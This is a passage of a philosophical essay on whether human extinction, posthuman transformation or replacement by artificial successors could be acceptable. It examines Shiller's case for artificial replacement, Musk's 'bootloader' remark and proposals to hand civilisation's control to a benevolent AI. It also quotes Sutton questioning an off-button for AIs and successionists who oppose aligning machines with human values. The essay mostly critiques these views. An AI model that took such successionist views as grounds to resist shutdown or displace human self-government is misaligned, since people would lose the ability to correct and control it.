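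People who are dying can also object to a delay. One defender of faster progress compares a government that blocks AI research to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The comparison would work if the operation endangered only the patient. Dying patients may choose surgery that has a 50% chance of killing them, but they may not demand a treatment that has even a 10% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital.

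Imposing a risk without everyone's consent isn't necessarily wrong. Aircraft fly over people who never agreed to it, and most of us accept this because the danger is tiny and we all benefit from air travel. A very small extinction risk might be justifiable for similar reasons if nearly everyone benefited and there were no safer way to get the same benefits. The risks that are often worth taking under Bostrom's model are far larger, and in many of those cases waiting would reduce them.

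## Whether turning into posthumans counts as survival

Launching superintelligence early could kill people who never agreed to the risk, whereas nobody dies if our descendants gradually become posthuman. This transformation is no loss on the total view if the posthumans live well, or on a person-affecting view, because it leaves nobody worse off. People would still disagree about whether humanity had ended or matured.

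### The case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for most people alive today to become posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond the present human maximum, whether for staying healthy, for thinking and understanding, or for enjoying life and responding well to other people. Someone who stayed healthy for 300 years but was no cleverer than we are would qualify.

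Bostrom imagines a change that starts modestly. Your bad knee heals, you remember names more easily, and you take up the saxophone instead of watching television. By your 170th birthday, you and your friends speak a language that has grown out of English, and you have invented art forms that no ordinary brain could appreciate. Bostrom thinks wanting this only extends what people already want. In a survey he cites, 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress.

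He also argues that posthumans could have many more kinds of experience than we can, so it would be surprising if ours included all the best ones. By the same reasoning, the range of possible posthuman lives probably includes some worse than any human has lived, and Bostrom accepts that some would be horrible. He sets aside the costs, the risks and the effects on society, so his argument shows at most that becoming posthuman could be good, and leaves open whether we should try.

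Ord applies a similar idea to the whole species. According to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he thinks reaching our full potential would probably involve being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and he says he doesn't love humanity for being *Homo sapiens*. He describes present-day humanity as in its earliest infancy. On this view, humanity would miss most of what it could become if it never changed.

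Even if it is better to be posthuman than human, it might not be good for a human to become one. In Bostrom's example, Joseph Haydn had a better life than Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man. But turning Bloggs into Haydn would destroy Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs might not survive to enjoy the result. Bostrom thinks people could avoid this by changing gradually, choosing each step freely, and keeping their old abilities, memories and relationships. He compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults remember almost nothing of infancy and have very different interests, but people don't usually think it is bad for a child to grow up.

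The comparison works for individuals but is less convincing for humanity. A child who grows up gets to enjoy being an adult, whereas most people alive during a transformation lasting centuries will die before it is complete.

### Five tests of continuity

We could judge whether humanity has survived by asking whether the posthumans descend from us biologically, whether individual people live on as posthumans, whether memory and culture continue, whether the posthumans share our values, and whether people agreed to each step. These tests give different results in hard cases.

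Suppose first that parents edit the genes of their embryos, and that their grandchildren live for 300 years and learn much faster than we do, but can't have children with unedited people. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, explains that definitions of a species generally combine shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. The grandchildren might therefore count as a new species, although they grow up in our homes and hear our stories. They had no say in the editing, just as other children have no say in their genes. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, describes the transhumanist view that parents should normally be free to choose such enhancements. But these parents have more to justify than usual, because they also limit whom their children can have children with.

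Suppose instead that people upload their minds, by having their brains scanned in enough detail for a computer to run them as programs. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an upload of you would not be you, even if it was conscious, because the program could be copied. If one copy was in France and another in China, and both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres also cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards uploading as an expensive way to kill yourself.

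The argument shows that two copies can't both be you, but a single upload might be. But it would be odd if your survival depended on whether somebody made a second copy. Parfit took such cases to show that identity isn't what matters, and that having a future person with the right psychological links to you could be about as good as ordinary survival. If Parfit is wrong and Pigliucci is right, everyone in a generation that uploads itself dies rather than becoming posthuman, having agreed to the procedure because they expected to survive it. That possibility seems a strong reason not to encourage everyone to upload while the question remains open.

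Finally, suppose our descendants in a million years, about 40,000 generations from now, have forgotten us and care about nothing we care about.

| Test | Gene-edited grandchildren | Uploaded minds | Descendants in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survival of individual people | No, as with any grandchildren | Disputed | No |
| Memory and culture | Yes | Yes, at first | No |
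| Shared values | Mostly | Yes, at first | No |
| Consent at each step | From the parents only | Only if people know whether they will survive | Possibly |

The last column suggests that descent matters little by itself. The existence of happy aliens in another galaxy would console few of us for the end of humanity, and it is hard to see why equally alien descendants should console us much more. Robin Hanson points out that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants even if they are very different. But what spreads our genes is a poor guide to what matters. Bostrom notes that a man today might best spread his genes by donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics.

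Consent helps determine whether a change wrongs anyone, but it doesn't ensure that anything survives. Each of the 40,000 generations might have agreed to its own small change without any of them choosing the final result.

Culture and values seem more important. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* describes a "thread" that connects us to the people of Pompeii. We still understand at once, for example, their sign warning visitors about a dog. The essay concludes that keeping humanity human should be as central to longtermism as preventing extinction. But posthumans might preserve that thread. Bostrom points out that someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. Beings with better memories might also know Pompeii better than we do. If posthumans preserved the thread and shared our main values, the clearest loss would be the human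 form of life.

### Partiality to human beings

People can regret that loss without believing that humans are the best beings in the universe. Bernard Williams makes this point in "The Human Prejudice", an essay that Grau (2016) reconstructs and defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, and that it is enough that they are important to us. His critics would rather value people for being rational or self-aware. He replies that these qualities, too, matter only because they matter to us, so valuing people for them is no better founded than being attached to human beings.

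Williams imagines that aliens who are wiser and better than we are conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspects that anyone who values only rationality and similar qualities would have to side with the aliens. Peter Singer accepts this implication. He thinks we should reject our instinct to defend our species in the very unlikely case that removing it was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. Another critic, Julian Savulescu, says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Williams thinks we could resist the aliens out of loyalty to our species, as people defend their culture against a group that wants to absorb it.

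In another version, the aliens kill nobody but painlessly remove our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Most of us would object to that too, which suggests that people can lose something important without dying. However, these aliens impose the change from outside. People who resist assimilation don't usually think that their grandchildren must never change, so loyalty to the species is a better objection to forced transformation than to one people choose.

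Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on facts about interbreeding or chromosomes. He thinks that if we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, we would hardly care. Grau answers that Williams had the everyday idea of a human being in mind, not the biological one, and that we would go on regarding the silicon half as human. This is a good defence of Williams, but it weakens the case against transformation. If the everyday idea can include people made of silicon, it might also include posthumans who grew up among us and still loved, joked and mourned in ways we could recognise, though it would not include the descendants in a million years.

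Williams's argument also doesn't establish how strong our loyalty should be. He knew that loyalty to ethnic groups often comes with lies and violence, and Grau doesn't try to decide how much being human should count. On this argument, we have a right to care about our own kind, but it doesn't follow that a world of posthumans would be worse.

### Whether humans and posthumans could live together

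Becoming posthuman doesn't have to be an all-or-nothing choice, since some people could change while others stayed as they are. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two views about this. On the coexistence view, we should create or become posthumans, but ordinary humans should continue to exist alongside them. On the replacement view, posthumans should take our place. Torres thinks that the first would lead to the second in practice, for roughly these reasons:

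1. Posthumans would run the world.
2. Ordinary humans would be of no use to them.
3. Humans would use up scarce resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes.
4. Posthumans would not keep beings who were useless and in the way.
5. So humans would soon die out.

The first premise is plausible if posthumans are far more intelligent than we are, but not if they merely live longer. The second may be true of the economy, but the first posthumans would have human parents and friends, whom they would presumably love. As for the third, hardly any of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so posthumans who could use the rest would give up very little by leaving us our planet. A civilisation determined to produce as much well-being as possible might still want the Earth as well, but posthumans who valued humans, or believed that humans had rights, would let us keep it.

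Most of the argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. People don't normally get rid of relatives who can no longer work, but we have treated other species much worse. *The choice before us*, the final chapter of a long essay against building superintelligence, notes that until about 40,000 years ago we shared the Earth with other beings who could speak and make tools, and that they died out at least partly because of us.

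In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) gives a more hopeful account of evolution. He is replying to two other critics of transhumanism, Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker, but his argument is also relevant to Torres's. He points out that more advanced forms of life don't have to wipe out earlier ones. Simple cells survived the arrival of complex ones, and birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. He adds that most transhumanists don't regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary or desirable.

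These examples show that coexistence is possible, but they concern very large groups. Thousands of species of birds are alive today, although many others have died out. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and posthumans might want the same land and energy we do. Our extinct relatives seem a closer comparison, although we, unlike them, could ask our successors for rights.

Coexistence would also have to last. If there is a 1% chance each century that posthumans stop protecting humans and humans then die out, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. So Torres may be right that coexistence would not last forever, even if posthumans are usually kind. But this calculation doesn't suggest that humans would die out soon, and it doesn't show that we would be safer without posthumans, who might protect us from other dangers.

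Humans might also disappear peacefully. If enhancement makes life much better, parents may choose it for their children until nobody is left who wants to remain an ordinary human. On the equivalence view, there would be nothing bad about this, and the real danger in Torres's argument is that posthumans will push humans aside or let them starve.

An argument that posthumans ought to replace us might start from Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects. Rueda considers extending this principle to the whole species, so that humanity should aim to have posthuman descendants if their lives would be best, but raises several objections. Even if we accepted the extension, it would apply only to what kind of children we should have. It wouldn't give anyone a reason to get rid of existing humans, or entitle posthumans to stop other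 people from having ordinary children.

Ćirković also responds to the fear that humans will disappear by saying that "disappear" should apply to beings who vanish without trace, not to beings who turn into something better that keeps human values, knowledge and creativity. This is reasonable if posthumans do keep them, but people who worry about transformation doubt that they will. Posthumans could descend from us peacefully and still care about none of the things that made us want a future.

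### Whether a faster change is worse

Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of what the previous one cared about. With four generations per century, about 67% of our concerns would remain after 1,000 years and less than 2% after 10,000. Slow change can therefore replace nearly everything we value without any generation noticing much difference. If new technology compressed the first 1,000 years of change into forty, the result would be the same, so anyone who cares only about what humanity finally becomes should be indifferent to the speed.

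But speed affects the people who live through the change. If it takes 1,000 years, nobody alive today will become posthuman unless medicine greatly extends their lives first, but if it takes forty, many of us might. A person-affecting view would count that as an advantage of the faster change, if people survive it and enjoy the result. But people who refused to change might, in old age, no longer be able to follow their own children's conversations.

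A slower change also leaves more time to discover mistakes. Suppose one of the forty steps has a harmful side effect that appears only after twenty years. If the steps are twenty-five years apart, people will find out before taking the next one, but if they are a year apart, people will have taken about twenty more, and it may be too late to go back. A fast change may also pressure people who hesitate, because they could soon be unable to compete for work. Consent is therefore worth more when people have had time to see what they are agreeing to.

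Refusing all change may not be possible. Ćirković argues that evolution would continue whatever we decided, and asks whether steering it would be worse. Ord puts humanity's age at about 200,000 years, so the later extinction would come after another five times that long. By then, natural evolution alone might have produced a different species. Someone who would accept that outcome can't object to transformation merely because *Homo sapiens* ends, though they can still object to how people bring it about.

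### When humans survive but no longer govern themselves

Humans could also keep their bodies, memories and families but lose control over their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a vision of success she found surprisingly common in San Francisco, in which humanity hands control of civilisation to a very powerful and benevolent AI that looks after everyone. An employee of a leading AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. Teslo doubts that democracy would mean anything in such a world, and asks when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it.

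A future in which an AI keeps humans comfortable passes the tests of descent, personal survival and culture at least as well as transformation into posthumans does. On the total view, it might be as good as later extinction. But the humans in it lack something important, because they don't govern themselves. Posthumans who do may have more of what we value in human life, even though they don't belong to our species. A future under the AI's care could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity hasn't died out.

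The argument for handing over control is that AIs would make better decisions. Forethought has published a defence of this view, which predicts that AIs will decide much better than we do on a range of important subjects and argues that they should be willing to revise their values after careful reflection. On Teslo's reading, the writer Scott Alexander would go further and let a godlike AI choose its own direction and ours, if we had built one and were satisfied that it was fully aligned with our interests. Teslo replies that it is unclear how we could ever be sure the AI was benevolent.

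Even if we could be sure, people want more than good decisions. Adults are free to make foolish choices about their own careers and marriages, even though a wise adviser might choose better for them. People can also rely on better judgement without giving up control. Patients, for example, follow their doctors' advice and can still leave the hospital. Forethought's argument gives us a reason to let AIs decide many things, but a much weaker reason to make the arrangement permanent. One generation might consent to it for themselves, but they can't consent for people born under it, who might want to govern themselves.

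*On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people would give up control gradually, and that the change would be partial and voluntary at first, then suddenly permanent and forced. People must therefore be able to reverse each step as well as agree to it, and a legal right to reverse it may not be sufficient. After two centuries in which AIs have made every important decision, people might still be allowed to take back control but not know how to use it.

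## Whether artificial successors could make up for human extinction

In replacement, humans die out and only artificial beings remain, whereas an AI that ran the world forever might keep humans alive. Some people think replacement could be good. Successionists hold that artificial beings should, or may, inherit the world from humanity. Barnett's case against delaying AI raises the same issue, because he thinks AIs that killed us might go on to create as much well-being as we would have.

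### An argument for stepping aside

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should let humanity die out and devote the Earth's resources to them. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. If a sacrifice on our part would make future generations far better off, and is small by comparison, we ought to make it, even if it changes who will exist.
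2. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, but without our ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires. Their lives could be much better than human lives.
3. The land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good if they supported such beings.
4. Humanity could die out comfortably by having fewer and fewer children, so the cost to living people would be low.
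5. So once we can make such beings, we should let humanity die out and make them instead.

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone or asking people to kill themselves, and accepts that people may have a right to have children. He thinks the last humans wouldn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", without calling it a strict duty. He also grants that readers who can't accept this conclusion may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

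Shiller defends the first premise with a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Most of us rely on this principle in the non-identity problem, where we object to a wasteful policy that leaves future people with a well-being of 20 instead of 80, even though it is worse for nobody because it also changes who is born. We seem to object to choosing lower well-being over higher. But if we could fill the world with artificial beings at 160, choosing humans at 80 would also be choosing lower over higher. One might reply that the wasteful policy harms people, while declining to create happier beings only fails to benefit them. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to draw when every choice leads to a different population.

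A better reply is that we owe later generations good lives, not the best possible lives. Parents who could have had a different, happier child haven't done anything wrong if the child they have is happy. On this view, 20 may be too low, but 80 is enough. Shiller points out that almost every large policy harms some future people, so we must let benefits count if we want to do anything. That is true, but benefits can count without counting so much that a flourishing species ought to be replaced by a happier one.

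The first premise is true on the total view. Creating 100 trillion artificial beings with lives worth 160 units each, instead of the same number of humans with lives worth 80, adds 8,000 trillion units. The artificial beings are also the better outcome on the average and critical-level views. Even people who are neutral about creating happy lives may agree, since they can think that if someone is going to exist, it is better for them to be happier. But they see no reason to create anyone, so they could be equally content if humanity died out and left nobody behind. The premise is false on the simplest person-affecting view, because neither the future humans nor the artificial beings exist in every outcome. Shiller calls the idea that we owe future generations little an extreme view with few adherents, and anyone who holds it will struggle to explain what is wrong with the wasteful policy.

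The fourth premise is easier to meet than it looks, because the loss has to be small only in comparison with the benefit. Suppose Scheffler is right that people need others to live after them, and that each of the 8 billion people alive today would lose 40 units by giving up on human descendants. The total loss would be 320 billion units, and the gain would be 25,000 times as large. But killing everyone painlessly would also cause a loss of 320 billion units, so Shiller's principle doesn't explain why replacement has to be voluntary. For that he needs a separate right not to be killed, along with the right to have children that he mentions. If people have these rights, humanity dies out only if everyone chooses it.

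### Whether successors would need our place

The third premise is the weakest if the successors can leave the Earth. Like posthumans, artificial beings who could use the rest of the Sun's energy would lose almost nothing by leaving us the planet. Shiller says that keeping a small number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity would fit the spirit of his proposal, but then humanity wouldn't have died out. A few million people who lived well might be enough to preserve what Frick values. The argument would then support making artificial beings as well as humans, or having fewer humans, but not extinction.

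A strict total utilitarian would still object. If the Earth could support ten times as many artificial beings as humans, each with a life worth 160 units of well-being, their total would be 160,000 trillion units, compared with 8,000 trillion for the humans. Keeping the planet for ourselves would forgo the difference, which is a tiny share of what the solar system could produce but enormous in absolute terms. Shiller accepts the implications of this reasoning. He says in a footnote that it is about as plausible as his own thesis that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings. This would end the suffering of wild animals by eliminating them. Readers who reject this stronger thesis already think that something other than total well-being can determine who gets the resources.

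Humans and artificial successors might not coexist for long, for the same reasons that humans might not survive long among posthumans. This is a good reason to be careful about creating successors but an odd reason to die out, since dying out would guarantee the outcome we feared.

We could also try to improve ourselves instead of creating artificial successors. Shiller expected this to be harder than starting from scratch, because our bodies weren't designed for easy repair and our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. He also expected AI to progress faster than efforts to cure human faults. AI has since improved quickly, but only in what machines can do. Nobody yet knows how to build a machine with a good life, or how to tell whether a machine has one.

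### Whether anything about humans is irreplaceable

Perhaps our imperfections make our lives better. People value what they struggle for, and a being who could get anything instantly might be happy but have a meaningless life. Shiller agrees that good lives contain obstacles, but he thinks humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery. We don't teach our children to handle money badly so they will appreciate financial security more. If some obstacles are valuable, such as mortality or a search for love that usually fails, we can build them into artificial lives.

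This answers the objection but creates another problem. If we design someone to be neurotic and unlucky in love because it will deepen their life, we are responsible for their unhappiness in a way that nobody is responsible for ours. They might reasonably ask us to remove the obstacle, and they would hardly be satisfied if we told them we had worked out that they were better off with it.

Shiller's other replies about diversity are that humans have much the same bodies, interests and goals, whereas artificial beings could differ from each other far more, and that our species has destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. But the first premise relies on the idea that nobody has a complaint about existing instead of someone happier. If that is right, it is hard to see who would be treated unfairly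 if we created ordinary humans.

One critic of successionism compares it to an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and smell better. Someone who loves the forest would refuse, even if they couldn't list everything the plastic version lacked. A defender replied that a better forest wouldn't be plastic. It might have trees as tall as redwoods, with peaches to pick and no mosquitoes, and most of us would be delighted if it existed. The defender is right about that, but also said they wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, and we can likewise want something better to exist without wanting it to replace what we already love.

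### What successors would have to be like

Shiller assumes we can give successors whatever traits we choose. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander considers what might happen if we can't. In his optimistic story, AIs are like cleverer humans. They live with us peacefully for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics, build monuments and make art we couldn't understand. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to real relationships. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip-making AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no experiences and no interest in anything that doesn't help it make more paperclips.

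Alexander expects something in between by default. He mainly asks whether any successors would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy. Consciousness matters most, because a galaxy of unconscious machines might contain nothing of value. He hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete us would also be conscious, but notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing similar.

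Shiller expects conscious machines because neurons control what we do, and artificial neurons could do the same job. Machines built from them might act just as we do, which would give us the same kind of evidence about their experiences as we have about those of animals. Such behavior is weaker evidence for AIs that have learned to talk by imitating human writing, since they could describe feelings without having any. Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made a conscious mind.

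That doubt won't necessarily stop a total utilitarian. Suppose that the artificial beings would be as numerous as future humans, that there is a probability p that they are conscious, and that they would score 160 if they are and 0 if they aren't. Replacement then has the higher expected total if

p × 160 > 80

which means any probability above 50%. If the Earth could support ten times as many of them, replacement would be better at any probability above 5%. Someone cautious enough to square probabilities would require about 22%. A small chance of consciousness can therefore seem to justify giving up a human future that is certain to be good.

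The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If artificial beings lived alongside us, we could study them for centuries before anyone had to decide whether humans were still needed. If we died out first and the machines were not conscious, no one would be left to discover this.

Whether successors are separate individuals affects both how many there are and how good their lives could be. Millions of copies of the same AI already run at once. If a million copies had identical happy lives, each containing 80 units of well-being, it isn't clear whether they would add 80 million units or only 80. A single mind spread across the galaxy also couldn't have a friend or learn from somebody who disagreed with it. Successors might share only some human interests. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics, because physics is useful. But Alexander suspects that music is a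 by-product of how the human brain works, so we shouldn't expect every intelligent being to have it.

Alexander is most confident that humans and AIs won't merge by default. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If he is right, we can't rely on gradual change to make replacement by AIs a kind of human survival.

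The table compares several kinds of successor with final extinction. In every case, humans are assumed to die out because they freely stop having children, so the only difference is what comes afterwards.

| Successors | Total view | Completing humanity's science | Preserving humanity itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy individuals with art, science and curiosity | Far better | Better | No better, unless they count as continuing humanity |
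| One vast, happy mind | Better, but it is unclear by how much | Better if it is curious | No better |
| Happy individuals with no interests we would recognise | Far better | No better | No better |
| Unconscious machines that do science | Equal | Slightly better at most | No better |
| An unconscious paperclip maker | Worse if it destroys good lives elsewhere | No better | No better |
| Conscious machines that suffer | Far worse | Better if they do science | No better |

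On the simplest person-affecting view, all six are no better or worse than final extinction, because the same 8 billion people live the same lives in each. Someone who gives weight to all the considerations in the table should rank the first kind of successor highest and the last lowest. The paperclip maker, like any successor without experiences that takes everything for itself, also belongs below final extinction. If we died out and left nothing behind, another intelligent species might evolve here, and any aliens would be safe from us. A machine that converted the whole galaxy would prevent that species from evolving and kill the aliens.

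These differences weaken Barnett's suggestion that a total utilitarian has little reason to fear AIs that kill us. The makers of such AIs would probably have failed to give them the intended goals. Nobody would have checked that these AIs were conscious or happy, so it would be luck if they were. Alexander similarly thinks that the work needed to make a successor we could be proud of is the same work that would let us trust AIs with decisions about humanity's future.

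How humans disappear also matters. The essay *varieties of doom* divides AI doom into seven layers that it treats as morally distinct. The outermost is "existential ennui", in which machines satisfy every human desire better than other people can. Humanity could die out this way without violence, but we might doubt that people had chosen it freely if companies had designed artificial companions to be irresistible. If people instead came to know an AI over many years, judged it kinder and wiser than themselves, and decided to leave the future to it rather than have children, nobody would be wronged, although Frick could still regret the result.

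### The charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", according to the report Alexander quotes. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page arguing at the party that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Shiller makes a similar but milder charge, comparing attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

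The charge is fair against someone who thinks a machine's pain wouldn't matter just because it was a machine's. But a person can give an artificial being's pain full weight and still want humans to continue. Parents who save for their own child's education don't believe that other children's suffering counts for less. Williams defended loyalty to human beings along these lines. Such loyalty could at most justify declining to give up our place to conscious machines. It would not justify mistreating them, or even preventing them from existing.

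Alexander tests the charge by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious. If we could defeat them with a computer virus, he thinks even Page would want us to do it. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His reason is that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that beings who would violate those rights aren't as superior as they think.

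His explanation doesn't appeal to loyalty, so more people can accept it, but it only covers cases where the aliens violate our rights, as they would by killing us. It gives no reason to think anything would be lost if they arrived after we had peacefully died out. Someone who objects to that needs a different kind of reason, such as partiality or the value of humanity itself. Alexander admits that he still feels some resistance to being replaced, even by ideal successors, and says he would be most willing to accept it if the AIs didn't use force.

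### What successionists claim

Some people predict that machines will replace us, others think it would be permissible to let them, and others think we should. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would outgrow us as children do and that we would fade away like aged parents. People who predict our replacement don't always approve of it. The AI company employee whom Teslo met, for example, thought we could no longer stop superintelligence, but he didn't prefer the future he expected.

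Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, separates what machines could do from what they will and should do. He once believed in replacement, and he still expects machines to surpass us in every way that matters, because people are never satisfied with the technology they have. But he now doubts that machines will replace us. He argues that nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity, because we all want to go on existing. He adds that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human body instead of abandoning it. The argument about investors is weak, because they can fund ever more capable machines without intending any of them to replace us. Shapiro considers the possibility that we give way through a series of small compromises, but says only that he isn't convinced.

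Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that replacement was desirable. Each of us will certainly die, and that gives nobody a reason to hurry.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, has defended a view closer to letting AIs do as they choose. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children shows why we might owe something to conscious AIs, but not that we must let them do as they like, since parents restrain a child who attacks people. People can also object to being killed without thinking that DNA is sacred, because they have a right to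 live whatever their bodies are made of.

Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, can sound equally detached. Alexander quotes a website that reads, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Someone can lack affinity for humans and still leave them in peace, so this too falls short of saying that humans should be replaced.

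The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks that we should create a successor. On the podcast *The Trajectory*, he interviews researchers about what comes after humanity and "how we should define and create a worthy successor". According to Shapiro, Faggella believes that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside, and that "potentia" is what matters, which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. Critics object that such an abstract standard could favour results that nobody wants. For example, if complexity were the only thing of value, the best universe might be random noise. One sympathetic reader replies that Faggella's real question is what kind of process should shape the future, and that asking it doesn't presuppose that AIs will replace us.

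Shapiro asks who gets to decide that humans should step aside. He argues that Faggella's view requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and that even if machines were superior, it wouldn't follow that they should take over the cosmos. The last point is right, but the rest doesn't apply to Shiller's version of the view. Shiller's argument requires artificial lives to be better for those who live them, and he could accept that humans are admirable and fully deserve to exist.

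Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a worthy successor. Samuel defines AI successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to keep machines down or even to align them with human values. Not everyone at the symposium was a successionist. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Samuel's definition also goes beyond Shiller, whose proposal depends on humans choosing what their successors will be like.

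### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) recalls that in August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On October 5, 2026, he seemed to treat that role as an achievement, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

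Torres (2026) collects several reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was now clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thought Musk was claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets the post more mildly, saying that Musk had recast his old warning but remained concerned about AI safety.

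The post contains too little to settle the matter. Musk was replying to someone who pointed out that he had used the abbreviation "SI" in 2014. President Trump had signed an executive order in late September renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk had just adopted the term and promised to rename one of his companies to match. In an interview, Musk has also said that he is "very pro-human" and wants humans to be "along for the ride", even if they end up as less than 1% of all intelligence, which is a form of coexistence. But by the standard in his post, humanity could succeed completely and then die out, since a bootloader has no further function once the main system is running.

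### Explaining the belief away

Successionism seems to have few adherents, but they hold positions "of great influence", according to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism quotes. Torres thinks the word is misleading because it covers only those who want entirely new machines to displace us, and not the many technologists who hope to become posthuman themselves, such as the investor Peter Thiel. Torres reports that when an interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for a long time before agreeing that it should, and then said that he wanted people to transform their hearts, minds and bodies. Torres is right that the two hopes differ, and the difference matters to anyone who cares about continuity.

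Häggström, who has also written about people who welcome the end of humanity, complained that Bostrom's surgery analogy left out the patients' consent. His complaint is stronger against a successionist who would allow AIs to take over by force, because Bostrom's patients could at least hope to be cured, whereas the successionist would offer humans nothing.

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why people find the view attractive. People who believe that AI might end humanity but want to be on the right side of history feel a tension. Some relieve it by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better if good people build the technology first. Others conclude that our replacement wouldn't be so bad, and they can draw on many older ideas about how flawed humans are.

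This may well be true of some successionists, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Shiller explains resistance to replacement in a similar way, attributing it to creatures' natural attachment to their own existence. AI builders' motive to think well of their creations and humans' motive to think well of humans are both reasons to examine the arguments more carefully. Shiller's argument still depends on there being too little room for everyone.

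## When one may cooperate with people who accept human extinction

Shiller would like humanity to give way to artificial beings, and Torres wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, but both would want to stop an AI that was about to kill everyone against their will. Whether Torres should accept Shiller's help depends on what Shiller accepts and on what the two of them would do together.

People accept extinction in different senses. Efilists intend it, whether or not anyone consents. Benatar would welcome it if people freely stopped having children, but he condemns killing. Many transhumanists look forward to a posthuman world and wouldn't mind if it eventually contained no ordinary humans. A company that builds dangerous AI to cure diseases wants everyone to live but tolerates a risk that everyone will die. Only the efilists want to kill anyone, but the company may be the most dangerous of the four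 because it might be able to cause extinction.

Forms of cooperation also differ in how much of the other party's work they support. Signing a statement supports only that statement, but a charity can often spend a donation however it likes. Employees contribute to much of what their employer does, and anyone can use published research. So it could be reasonable to sign a statement alongside someone whose charity you would never fund.

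### Sharing an aim and helping it along

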